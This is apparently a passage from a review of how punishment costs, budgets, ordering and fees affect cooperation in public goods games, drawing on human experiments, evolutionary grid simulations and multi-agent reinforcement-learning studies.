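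Offenders may not need to reason their way down a list. Kleiman's later book, also called *When Brute Force Fails*, includes a simulation that samil's *Crime - punishment simulator* reproduces in code. In it, a probation officer can punish at most eight violators a week. Each probationer becomes more likely to break the rule after getting away with it and less likely after being punished, which makes them more like reinforcement learners than Al and Bob are.

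### How people respond to an announced order

*Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) reports an online experiment that tested an announced collection order. Ten players each owed 100 points and could settle early for about 90. The experimenter could collect the full 100 from only one player who refused. If all ten refused, they would lose an average of only 10 points each.

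When the experimenter picked the target at random, 44% of players settled. Telling players their place in the order raised the rate by 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When players also saw their place move up as others settled, the rate was 32 points higher than under random targeting.

The live updates probably helped because they made the decision much simpler. Each player can wait until they are next in line, whereas without the updates, the player in tenth place has to trust that nine others will work out that they should pay. About a quarter of players still refused to settle, although theory predicts that everyone should.

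Settling with players one at a time is also slow. Chassang and colleagues give the example of ten players who each take 10 seconds to respond once they are next on the list, so only five would settle in a 50-second game. They suggest dividing a large population into small groups, each with its own list and share of the budget, so that several people are next at the same time.

*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports a smaller but more practical result from a field trial in Lima, which divided 13,432 people with overdue property taxes into two groups. The city used its usual methods on one group. In the other, it threatened about 400 people at a time with garnishment (taking the money from their bank accounts) and gave them a deadline of about six weeks. When someone paid, the city threatened the next person. The city carried out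 531 garnishments under the usual methods and 533 under the new one, but collected 9.2% more tax under the new one. Correcting for the influence of large payments reduced the estimated gain to 7.5%.

People near the top of the list became much more likely to pay, but those in the lowest group became slightly less likely to. People at the bottom can therefore learn from an announced order that they are safe for now. Because people were slow to pay, Kapon and colleagues suggest that it may be better to threaten more people than the budget can cover, which goes against the simple theory.

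Agents who can't comply use up punishments without changing their behaviour. Suppose an enforcer works down a list of a large population and can punish 20% of it, but 40% of people are unable to comply. Halfway down the list, those people have used up the whole budget (40% of half the population is 20%). Chassang and colleagues show that everyone below that point can ignore the threat.

Chassang and colleagues point out that agents can also defeat the order by colluding. In the ten-agent example, agents 1 and 2 would each end up 18 worse off if they free-rode and paid the fine. The other eight would each gain 12, so they could each contribute 4.5 to cover the combined loss of 36 and still keep 7.5.

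### Spending the budget on rewards first

When few agents contribute, a fixed budget allows a larger reward per contributor than fine per free-rider, because it is split among fewer agents. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) therefore studied a budget that an institution can use for both rewards and fines. Rewards are split equally among the contributors in each group and fines equally among the free-riders. Strategies that earn more than average spread through the population.

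In one of their settings, groups of five play a public goods game in which contributing costs 1 and the multiplier is 2. A free-rider earns 0.6 more than a contributor. If each unit spent reduces a free-rider's payoff by one unit, deterring one free-rider requires a budget of just over 0.6 per group. Deterring five at once requires just over 3, because the budget has to cover all of them. With a budget between these amounts, fines alone lead to full cooperation or none, depending on how many agents contribute at the start.

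Rewards have the opposite problem. A budget just above 0.6 makes it worthwhile to be the only contributor in a group, but the institution must pay about 3 per group each round to keep all five contributing. With budgets between these amounts, rewards alone lead to a lasting mixture of contributors and free-riders.

Chen and colleagues show that the institution does best by rewarding contributors until half the population contributes, then switching to fines. If fines have more effect per unit spent than rewards, it should switch earlier. In their example, their model implies that with this switch, a budget of about 1.55 per group is enough to reach full cooperation from any starting point, roughly half of what rewards or fines alone would need. Once everyone contributes, the institution rarely has to spend anything.

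In the model, the institution never rewards a free-rider or fines a contributor, so the results don't cover misdirected punishment. Individual agents with a similar budget may also spend it differently than the institution does. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' Llama agents, for example, rewarded far more than they punished even though contributions were high.

### When speed matters more than the budget

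The budgets discussed so far renew every round. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) studies a punisher with a fixed stock of punishments for the whole game. Its main example is a government that wants to silence activists. The activists get chances to speak out one at a time, at random moments, and speaking out becomes more worthwhile as more of them do it. The government also gets chances to act at random moments, and each time it can punish one randomly chosen activist who has spoken out.

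If everyone acts at the same moment, as in a demonstration, the number of punishments the government has available is crucial. To rule out mass participation, the share of people it can punish must exceed the gain from taking part divided by the loss from being punished. With a gain of 12 and a loss of 30, the share must exceed 40%, so deterring ten people takes five punishments, as in the earlier example with random targets.

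If people act one at a time and the punisher reacts quickly, far fewer punishments may be enough. Suppose a person gains at most 12 by offending, a punished person loses 30, and the punisher has one punishment left. If two people have already offended, a third expects to lose at most 10 and offends. The punisher can't prevent this, so after a second offence it has no reason to save its punishment and uses it at once. A would-be second offender therefore expects to lose 15 and doesn't offend. But the first offender may go unpunished, because using the only punishment on them would free everyone else to offend. Jehiel and Leduc's formula gives at most one offender in this case, and none if the punisher starts with two punishments, however many people there are.

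A more severe punishment can make this worse. If the target loses 50 instead of 30, a punisher with one punishment may have to tolerate up to three offenders. The threat of punishing one offender at random would still deter a fourth, who would expect to lose 12.5, so the punisher has more reason to save the punishment. The problem disappears if the punisher can identify individuals and commit to punishing the first offender, because then nobody wants to be first, even if there is only one punishment.

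The size of the stock of punishments matters again when some agents are fearless, meaning they offend whatever the threat. A punisher that can't recognise them has to punish them like anyone else, so it needs more punishments than there are fearless agents. If it can recognise them, it can ignore them and keep one punishment to deter the rest. Tang and colleagues' rule for learning agents similarly saves fees by reducing punishment of opponents that don't respond to it.

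### When punishment uses up later contributions

In *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games*, Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) let fines reduce what players could contribute in later rounds. Seventy-two people, half of them with punishment and half without, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. The first round had the same payoffs as the running example, but players began each later round with what they had left from the previous one, plus 2 tokens.

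Small fines cost the punisher about a third of what the target lost, and larger fines cost a larger share. Taking 3 tokens cost about 1, while taking 30 cost 23.5.

Early fines could greatly reduce a group's later wealth. If everyone contributed everything, the group's wealth would grow by 60% a round, and a token destroyed in round 1 would have grown to about 7,500 by the end of round 20. The real losses were much smaller because the average group earned far less than it would have under full cooperation.

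Groups with punishment ended up no richer on average than groups without it. They contributed a slightly larger share of their wealth, but the cost of punishment cancelled the benefit. One group with punishment contributed a high share in most rounds and still finished about as poor as the second-worst group without punishment.

Groups' outcomes seemed to depend on how punishment began. In groups where all the high contributors punished someone in the first round, the targets often retaliated soon afterwards, and groups with early retaliation tended to finish poorer. Fines also did less to raise contributions in groups that began harshly. This evidence is weak, because only nine groups had punishment and the difference in final wealth between groups with and without early retaliation narrowly missed statistical significance. The direct link between harsh first-round punishment and final wealth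 was weaker still.

The rules also gave free-riders an advantage in any feud. Before the first punishment stage, a lone free-rider among three full contributors had 44 tokens while each contributor had 24, so the free-rider could afford the heaviest fines.

An earlier version (2010) of the paper by Gürerk, Rockenbach and Wolff was more optimistic about punishment. It emphasised that groups with punishment kept contributing a steady share of their wealth, while the share fell in groups without it. Groups with punishment lost wealth at first but caught up, and the paper suggests that they would have pulled ahead in a slightly longer game. Rockenbach and Wolff also mention an experiment by Gächter and others, with fewer rounds and a constant fine-to-fee ratio, that had similar results.

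### What might change with learning agents

The studies in this section did not test reinforcement learners or language models, so the following points are inferences. The closest evidence is a simulation by Mahmoud and colleagues. Its most successful agents spent more on punishing the worst defectors, but they also divided their budgets among their neighbours, so concentrating punishment can't alone explain their success.

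A reinforcement learner may have to pay many fines before it changes its behaviour. Suppose ten agents free-ride all the time. Each time an agent free-rides without being fined, its probability of free-riding rises by 5 percentage points, up to 100%, and each fine lowers it by 10. If the enforcer fines two free-riders at random each round, the probability rises on average whenever more than six agents free-ride, so the group stays near its starting point. If the enforcer works down a list instead, it can reform the agents in turn, but each needs at least ten fines to stop free-riding completely, which makes at least 100 fines in total. Agents who reasoned perfectly would need none. A budget that looks large enough for one round could run out long before the enforcer reaches the end of the list.

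A learner also can't respond to an order it doesn't know about. Kleiman made the same point about people in a 2005 report, writing that a threat doesn't deter people who don't perceive it. A designer could add each agent's current place on the list to its observations, but the agent would still have to train in different positions to learn what the number means. A language model could read its place in the prompt. Chassang and colleagues' results suggest that the designer should update the number every round, though models may not need this as much as people do.

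Several punishers also have to agree on a target. Suppose six agents can each take 10 from a free-rider, so their combined budget is still 60. If each picks a different free-rider, every target loses 10, which is less than the 12 it gains by free-riding, so none has a reason to stop. If three pick the same free-rider, it loses 30. A shared list of targets would solve this if the punishers followed it even when a fee gave them a reason to leave the punishing to others.

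Whether fines reduce later contributions depends on the environment. In the versions of Clean Up with a fine of 50, a fine lowers the target's score but not its ability to clean the river. Removing the target for 50 steps temporarily takes away that ability, so in this respect removal is more like the fines in Rockenbach and Wolff's game.

Concentrating threats on a few agents at a time is just as useful to a hostile punisher. Jehiel and Leduc's government does this to stop people from cooperating with one another, and a fast agent with a small budget might do the same to a group of learners. In the ten-agent example, a hostile agent could threaten to fine the first two contributors on the list. Contributing already costs them 12, so they free-ride, and the hostile agent can then threaten the next two.

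A well-meaning enforcer with an equal budget would not necessarily prevent this. If both work through the same list, agents 1 and 2 lose 30 whether or not they contribute, so they free-ride for the extra 12. The enforcer then spends both of its fines on them every round, while the hostile agent moves on to agents 3 and 4.

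## What do costs and budgets do to second-order free-riding?

Unlike a single enforcer, peers can leave the punishing to each other. In the running example, a contributor who spends 5 tokens at 3:1 to reform a free-rider comes out 3 tokens ahead in the next round, while a bystander comes out 8 ahead. Each contributor would rather punish than let the free-riding continue, but would most like someone else to do it.

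### How a fee affects who steps forward

Suppose the three contributors decide at the same time, can't communicate, and all punish with the same probability. One punishment is enough to reform the free-rider, and more have no further effect. A contributor is indifferent between punishing and not punishing when the chance that neither of the others punishes equals the fee divided by the benefit. If the reform lasts one round, that ratio is 5/8, so each contributor punishes about 21% of the time, and nobody punishes in 49% of cases. If the reform lasts ten rounds, the benefit rises to 80 tokens, each contributor punishes 75% of the time, and nobody punishes in fewer than 2% of cases.

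A higher price makes it more likely that nobody punishes, even when punishing is well worth its cost. At a price of 1:1, deterrence takes 13 tokens. Over ten rounds, each contributor would punish about 60% of the time, and the free-rider would escape in about 7% of cases. Adding contributors has a similar effect. With ten contributors instead of three, and the same 5-token cost and 80-token benefit for each, a contributor would punish only 27% of the time, and the free-rider would escape in almost 5% of cases.

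*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* describes an experiment with people that has the same structure. One member of a group of four can steal half the money of each of the other three. If at least one victim pays to reclaim it, everyone gets their original amount back, so each victim would prefer that another paid. In the second half of the game, the thief also incurs a penalty, which is the same however many victims act.

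The fee isn't the only reason to leave punishment to others. As Dasgupta and Musolesi note, a punisher is also exposed to retaliation.

### Savable, expiring and capped budgets

Spending from a savable budget works like paying a fee, so the budget doesn't change the comparison between punishing and waiting for someone else to punish. If the budget instead expires and renews every round, a contributor who spends five points punishing the free-rider ends up 8 tokens ahead, the same as a bystander, and has no reason to wait.

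But a free-rider with five expiring points can also spitefully take 15 tokens from a contributor at no cost. Even punishment aimed at free-riders may become excessive. If all three contributors spend five points each on the same free-rider, it loses 45 tokens when 15 would have been enough. A fee gives contributors a reason not to punish when they expect someone else to do it.

Contributors again have a motive to hold back from punishing if an expiring budget has to last a whole episode, because each would prefer the others to use up their points first.

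A tight cap can also remove the advantage of leaving punishment to others. If each player can spend at most 2 points at 3:1, one punisher takes 6 tokens from a free-rider and two take 12. Twelve tokens only cancels the gain from free-riding, so all three contributors have to punish to make it a net loss, and any who stays out loses the benefit of the sanction too.

Each contributor now risks paying for a sanction that fails. Punishing costs 2 tokens and brings in 8 if the other two also punish, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that both punish is above one in four. If those two decide independently, each must be more likely than not to punish. The group can therefore settle into either everyone punishing or nobody punishing. The table shows how the cap affects the chance of a fine above 12 tokens.

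| Cap per player | Most one player can take | Punishers needed, out of three | Success if each acts 90% of the time | Success if each acts 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 | 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 3 points | 9 | 2 | 97% | 50% |
| 4 points | 12 | 2 | 97% | 50% |
| 5 points | 15 | 1 | 99.9% | 88% |

With a cap of 3 or 4, the third contributor can again leave the work to the other two.

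A cap interferes less with spite, because hurting a contributor doesn't require reaching a threshold. A free-rider with 2 points can take 6 tokens from a contributor without anyone's help. A cap so low that deterrence requires all three contributors to punish may therefore weaken deterrence more than spite. This conclusion is based on arithmetic, not an experiment, and assumes that the players know what they stand to gain.

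### When punishing repays the punisher

Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, works out when a punisher recovers the cost even though bystanders do better. Let p be the price of a unit of punishment and q what it takes from the target. Let c be the net cost of contributing one unit, and b what that unit brings each other member. Punishing pays when

p < qb/c

In the running example, p is 1, q is 3, b is 0.4 and c is 0.6, so each token spent on punishment returns 2 to the punisher. The formula assumes that a free-rider responds to fines by contributing until its net cost equals what it lost. A fine of 15 tokens, which costs the punisher 5, therefore leads to 15/0.6 = 25 tokens of contributions, which bring each other player 10. But 25 tokens is more than one round's contribution, so the punisher receives the full 10 only if the group stays together long enough for the free-rider to contribute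 them all.

With these payoffs, punishers gain more than the fee at any fine-to-fee ratio above 1.5:1. This fits Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, where contributions fell at 1:1 but not at the higher ratios. But some people still punished in the last round, when nobody could gain from it, so the match doesn't show that people punished for profit.

Roberts also simulated evolving populations in which the agents with the highest payoffs left the most offspring. Agents played in groups of three, inherited separate tendencies to contribute and to punish, and could punish only free-riders. When free-riders ignored punishment, only about 1% of agents contributed and almost none punished. When free-riders responded to their losses, contributions reached 94% and about half the agents punished. Those agents met the same partners 20 times. With four meetings, contributions were almost as high,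 but only about a third of agents punished. With one meeting, fewer than 2% punished.

Punishers don't take over completely because a second punisher adds little once the first has acted. If it adds nothing, Roberts calculates that the two types do equally well when the share of punishers is

1 − pc/(qb)

This assumes that the chance of having a punisher in the group equals the punishers' share of the population. In this model, that share falls gradually to zero as the sanction cost rises. With the payoffs of the running example, punishers would make up 97% of the population at 50:1, 63% at 4:1, 50% at 3:1, 25% at 2:1 and 0% at 1.5:1.

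The result depends on natural selection as well as on the size of the fee. An agent's number of offspring depends on everything it earned over its lifetime, including the late benefits of early punishment, whereas the simple Q-learner described earlier stopped punishing after its first fee.

### Second-order free-riding among trained agents

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, study the problem directly in reinforcement learners. They begin with ten learners in a one-step game. Each can contribute, free-ride, stay out for a fixed payoff, or contribute and also punish every free-rider at a fee of k each. Training compares the value of punishing with that of contributing without punishing, and the difference is

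−k × (expected number of free-riders among the others)

With a fee of 0.35 and nine others who each free-ride half the time, this comes to about −1.6. As long as there is anyone to punish, training pushes agents to leave punishment to others, and the strength of this push is proportional to the fee. According to Dong and colleagues, the population ends up without cooperation from any starting point. If punishers also fine contributors who don't punish, some starting points lead to stable punishment. The game has only one step, though, so punishers can't benefit later from free-riders who start contributing, and that benefit drives Roberts's result.

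Dong and colleagues then trained agents in Clean Up and Harvest. Each agent had one network for its ordinary actions and another for rewarding or fining other agents. Each reward or fine cost the agent giving it a tenth of what the target gained or lost. The researchers chose this cost so that agents would be willing to reward and fine others, but wouldn't do so too freely.

In Clean Up, some apple-eaters learned to reward the agents that cleaned, while others ate apples without rewarding the cleaners, so the group's reward rose and fell. To stop this, Dong and colleagues trained agents that behaved similarly in the game to also reward and fine others similarly. Cooperation then became stable. When they removed this part of the training, the group's reward dropped significantly, especially in larger groups.

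Training agents to conform spreads the cost of sanctioning without lowering it. But by the end of training in Clean Up, the agents were rewarding cleaners and no longer fining free-riders, so this is better evidence about who bears the cost of rewards than of punishment. If most apple-eaters fined cleaners, the same training could also push the rest to do so.

### Sharing the work

The other models of shared punishment simulate evolving populations, not trained agents. Most place players on a grid, where they interact only with their neighbours and sometimes copy those who earn more. The grid can reduce second-order free-riding. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, free-riders end up between the punishers and the contributors who don't punish. The two groups then compete with the free-riders instead of each other, and the punishers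 compete more successfully.

*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) adds a lottery that requires a fixed fraction of the contributors in each group to punish. If there is at least one punisher, every free-rider pays the fine, and the punishers split a cost equal to the total fines, a 1:1 ratio. In the running example, a 15-token fine would cost a single punisher 15 tokens, or three punishers 5 each.

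If anyone can meet anyone, and the fine and the fraction of punishers are large enough, the population ends up either all contributing or all free-riding, depending on how many contribute at the start. On a grid, the outcome also depends on how many contributors punish at a time. In one setting, free-riding was widespread both when nobody punished and when every contributor did, but it died out when half of them punished at a time. The punishers also had to change over time, because when the same contributors always punished, free-riders beat both them and the other contributors.

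Nobody in this model can refuse a turn at punishing. The model shows that a group can bear the cost of punishment if its members share it, but not that members would choose to take their turns. Designers of learning agents would have to enforce the rota or give agents a reason to follow it.

In *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2013), conditional punishers spend more when their group contains more punishers. In a group of five, a lone conditional punisher pays a quarter of the usual fee and imposes a quarter of the usual fine. With two, each pays and imposes half, so together they take four times as much from a free-rider as one does alone. With four, each pays and imposes the full amounts. Such agents would waste less under the two-point cap, where a lone punisher pays for a sanction that can't work.

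Conditional punishers have the same fine-to-fee ratio as unconditional punishers, who always impose the full fine. When punishing was expensive, the conditional punishers did better, and they needed smaller fines than the unconditional punishers did to displace contributors who don't punish. When punishing was cheap, the unconditional punishers did better because their fines were larger.

In Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, some punishers double both the fee they pay and the fine they impose in any group where at least half the members contribute, while others always impose the standard fine. With a multiplier of 2.5 and a fee of 0.4, free-riders lost their dominance once the standard fine reached about 0.46. When the punishers doubled their fines in groups where fewer than half contributed, the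 standard fine had to reach about 0.54. Once the fee rose above roughly 0.7, free-riding returned under both rules.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens at the borders between contributors and free-riders. A free-rider who starts contributing there helps keep neighbouring groups above the halfway mark, where fines are heavier, whereas one who starts contributing among other free-riders soon goes back to free-riding.

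The 15% reduction comes from comparing the two doubling rules, although their abstract describes it as an advantage over uniform punishment. It refers to the standard fine, not to total spending. Just above the threshold, the punishers who double their fines made up about 80% of the population, so a free-rider in a mostly cooperative group usually faced fines well above the standard.

In all of these models of shared or conditional punishment, punishers can fine only free-riders, so the models can show who bears the cost of punishment but not whether sharing it would also lower the cost of spite.

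### Paying in advance

A group can also collect money for punishment before anyone free-rides, which makes contributors who leave the cost to others easy to spot even when there is nobody to punish. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) simulates this on a grid. Contributing to the public good costs 1, and paying into the punishment fund costs another 1. Free-riders pay the full fine. Second-order free-riders, who contribute to the public good but not to the fund, pay either the full fine or half of it.

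Paying into the fund is the better choice only if the fine for not paying exceeds the payment. If non-payers are charged half the full fine, the full fine has to be above 2. At 1.99, non-payers replaced the payers and the fund ran out, while at 2.01 the payers replaced the non-payers and the fund stayed in surplus. In some settings, once the non-payers had gone, the fund could stay solvent even with half the population free-riding.

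Perc concludes that second-order free-riders threaten the fund more than ordinary free-riders do. This is partly because payers and non-payers can't coexist for long in this model, and wherever non-payers survive, they have driven out the payers. The sharp change at a fine of 2 is therefore unlikely to carry over exactly to a population where some people keep paying out of habit or conviction.

*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) leaves out the fines for non-payers and has people who pay into a punishment fund compete with people who punish individually. Individual punishers pay nothing once the free-riders have gone, while fund contributors pay every round. Individual punishers win under most conditions, but in some cases the two kinds of punisher undermine each other and free-riders take over.

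Rewards may also lead agents to pay for punishment. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) models a separate fund that rewards cooperation, including payments for punishment. With this fund, a large population can move from free-riding to paying for punishment, after which the reward fund disappears.

Some evidence suggests that people accept fines for not contributing to punishment. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* cites an experiment by Traulsen and others in which most participants chose a punishment fund when it also punished second-order free-riders. In the earlier experiment that charged players for the right to punish, they could refuse to pay without penalty, and most did.

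### A fee can also weaken antisocial punishers

Free-riders who punish contributors also face second-order free-riding, because other free-riders can leave the cost of punishing to them. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) simulates four types of player on a grid: contributors who punish free-riders, contributors who don't punish, free-riders who punish contributors, and free-riders who don't punish. Both kinds of punishment carry the same fee for the punisher and the same fine for the player punished.

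With a public-good multiplier of 3 and groups of five, contributors die out if no one punishes or if the only other players are free-riders who punish them. But they can survive if there are also free-riders who don't punish. In a group with two contributors, free-riders who don't punish save the fee that punishing free-riders pay, which is half the maximum.

Free-riders who don't pay the fee therefore spread near contributors, at the expense of free-riders who do. These non-paying free-riders form a thin layer around clusters of punishing contributors and shield them from the antisocial punishers. The punishing contributors can beat the free-riders in this layer, though they can't beat antisocial punishers directly. With a maximum fine of 0.8 and a maximum fee of 0.36, the punishing contributors eventually took over the whole grid.

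The fee has to be neither too low nor too high. Antisocial punishers survived or won when it was low, and both types of contributor died out when it was too high for the size of the fine. If punishing is free, as with a budget that renews and expires, the two types of free-rider earn the same, so nothing drives the protective layer to grow.

When the multiplier was 3.8, high enough for contributors to survive without punishment, antisocial punishers still died out except within a small range of fees and fines.

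Antisocial punishers earn less than their neighbours, who then stop copying them. This differs from the effect of a fee that makes each agent punish more selectively, because the players here don't change whom they punish. Once punishing contributors have taken over, nobody free-rides, so nobody is punished.

The mechanism needs a large population with stable neighbourhoods. Szolnoki and Perc find that if anyone can meet anyone, contributors die out whenever the multiplier is below the group size. Even on a grid of 640,000 players, the cluster that eventually took over barely survived the early stages. A game of Clean Up with five or seven agents has no room for such clusters. The model also leaves out contributors who punish one another.

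### Paying the punishers

Designers can instead offset the cost of punishing by rewarding agents who punish. In *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), punishers keep the fines they collect from free-riders. A punisher can recover at most the free-rider's share of what the punisher's own contribution produced. With a multiplier of 3.5 and groups of five, that share is 0.7, so punishing can be profitable whenever the fee for punishing is below 0.7.

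These punishers survived even when anyone could meet anyone. On a grid, they supported cooperation at lower fines and higher fees than punishers who kept nothing did. But they could not abuse the payment, because in the model they could take money only from free-riders.

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested paid punishment with human participants. In most of their experiments, a punisher could choose any target. In the first, 950 people had $20 each and either kept it all or gave half to someone else. Depending on the version, an outsider could take $5 or $10 from them whether or not they shared. Judging from the potential recipients' average earnings, about 58% of people shared with no punisher, 59% with an unpaid one, and 49% when the punisher earned a bonus for punishing.

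In a second experiment, with 668 people, a 5-cent bonus increased punishment of people who kept everything from 51% to 72%, and of people who shared from 8% to 23%. The bonus therefore made punishment less well targeted. If half the people share, the proportion of punishment that falls on them rises from about 14% to 24%.

The extra punishment of people who shared doesn't explain why sharing fell. At these rates, with a fine of $10, keeping the money earned $5.70 more than sharing when the punisher was unpaid and $5.10 more when the punisher was paid, so payment slightly reduced the financial incentive to be selfish. People also shared less in the first round with a paid punisher, before anyone had fined them. Alam and Rai argue that payment makes the punisher's motive unclear, so people expect to lose money even if they share, and they see the game as being about making money.

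To test this, the researchers told 994 people that they were playing with either a paid or an unpaid punisher, but a program set the fines. It always fined people who kept the money and never those who shared. Over eight rounds, sharing increased in both groups, but the gap between them didn't close. In another experiment, the researchers told some people that the punisher could fine only those who kept everything. Under that rule, paying the punisher no longer reduced sharing.

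People didn't foresee the harm. Potential recipients could expect to earn about 17% less with a paid punisher than with none, but when they could choose, 43% wanted a paid punisher, 25% wanted an unpaid one and 33% wanted none.

These punishers were outsiders with no stake in whether the others cooperated, unlike a contributor who gains 8 tokens when a free-rider starts contributing. But Alam and Rai found the same basic effect in a public goods game. All of their participants were from the United States.

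A reinforcement learner that can't observe the payment has no reason to distrust a paid punisher, so it would respond only to the fines, which in the second experiment would have favoured sharing slightly more than before. Payment can still misdirect punishment among learners. When Schmid and colleagues' agents kept the fines they imposed, most of the fines fell on cooperators. A language model could read about the payment in its prompt, but whether it would then cooperate less, as people did, is an open question.
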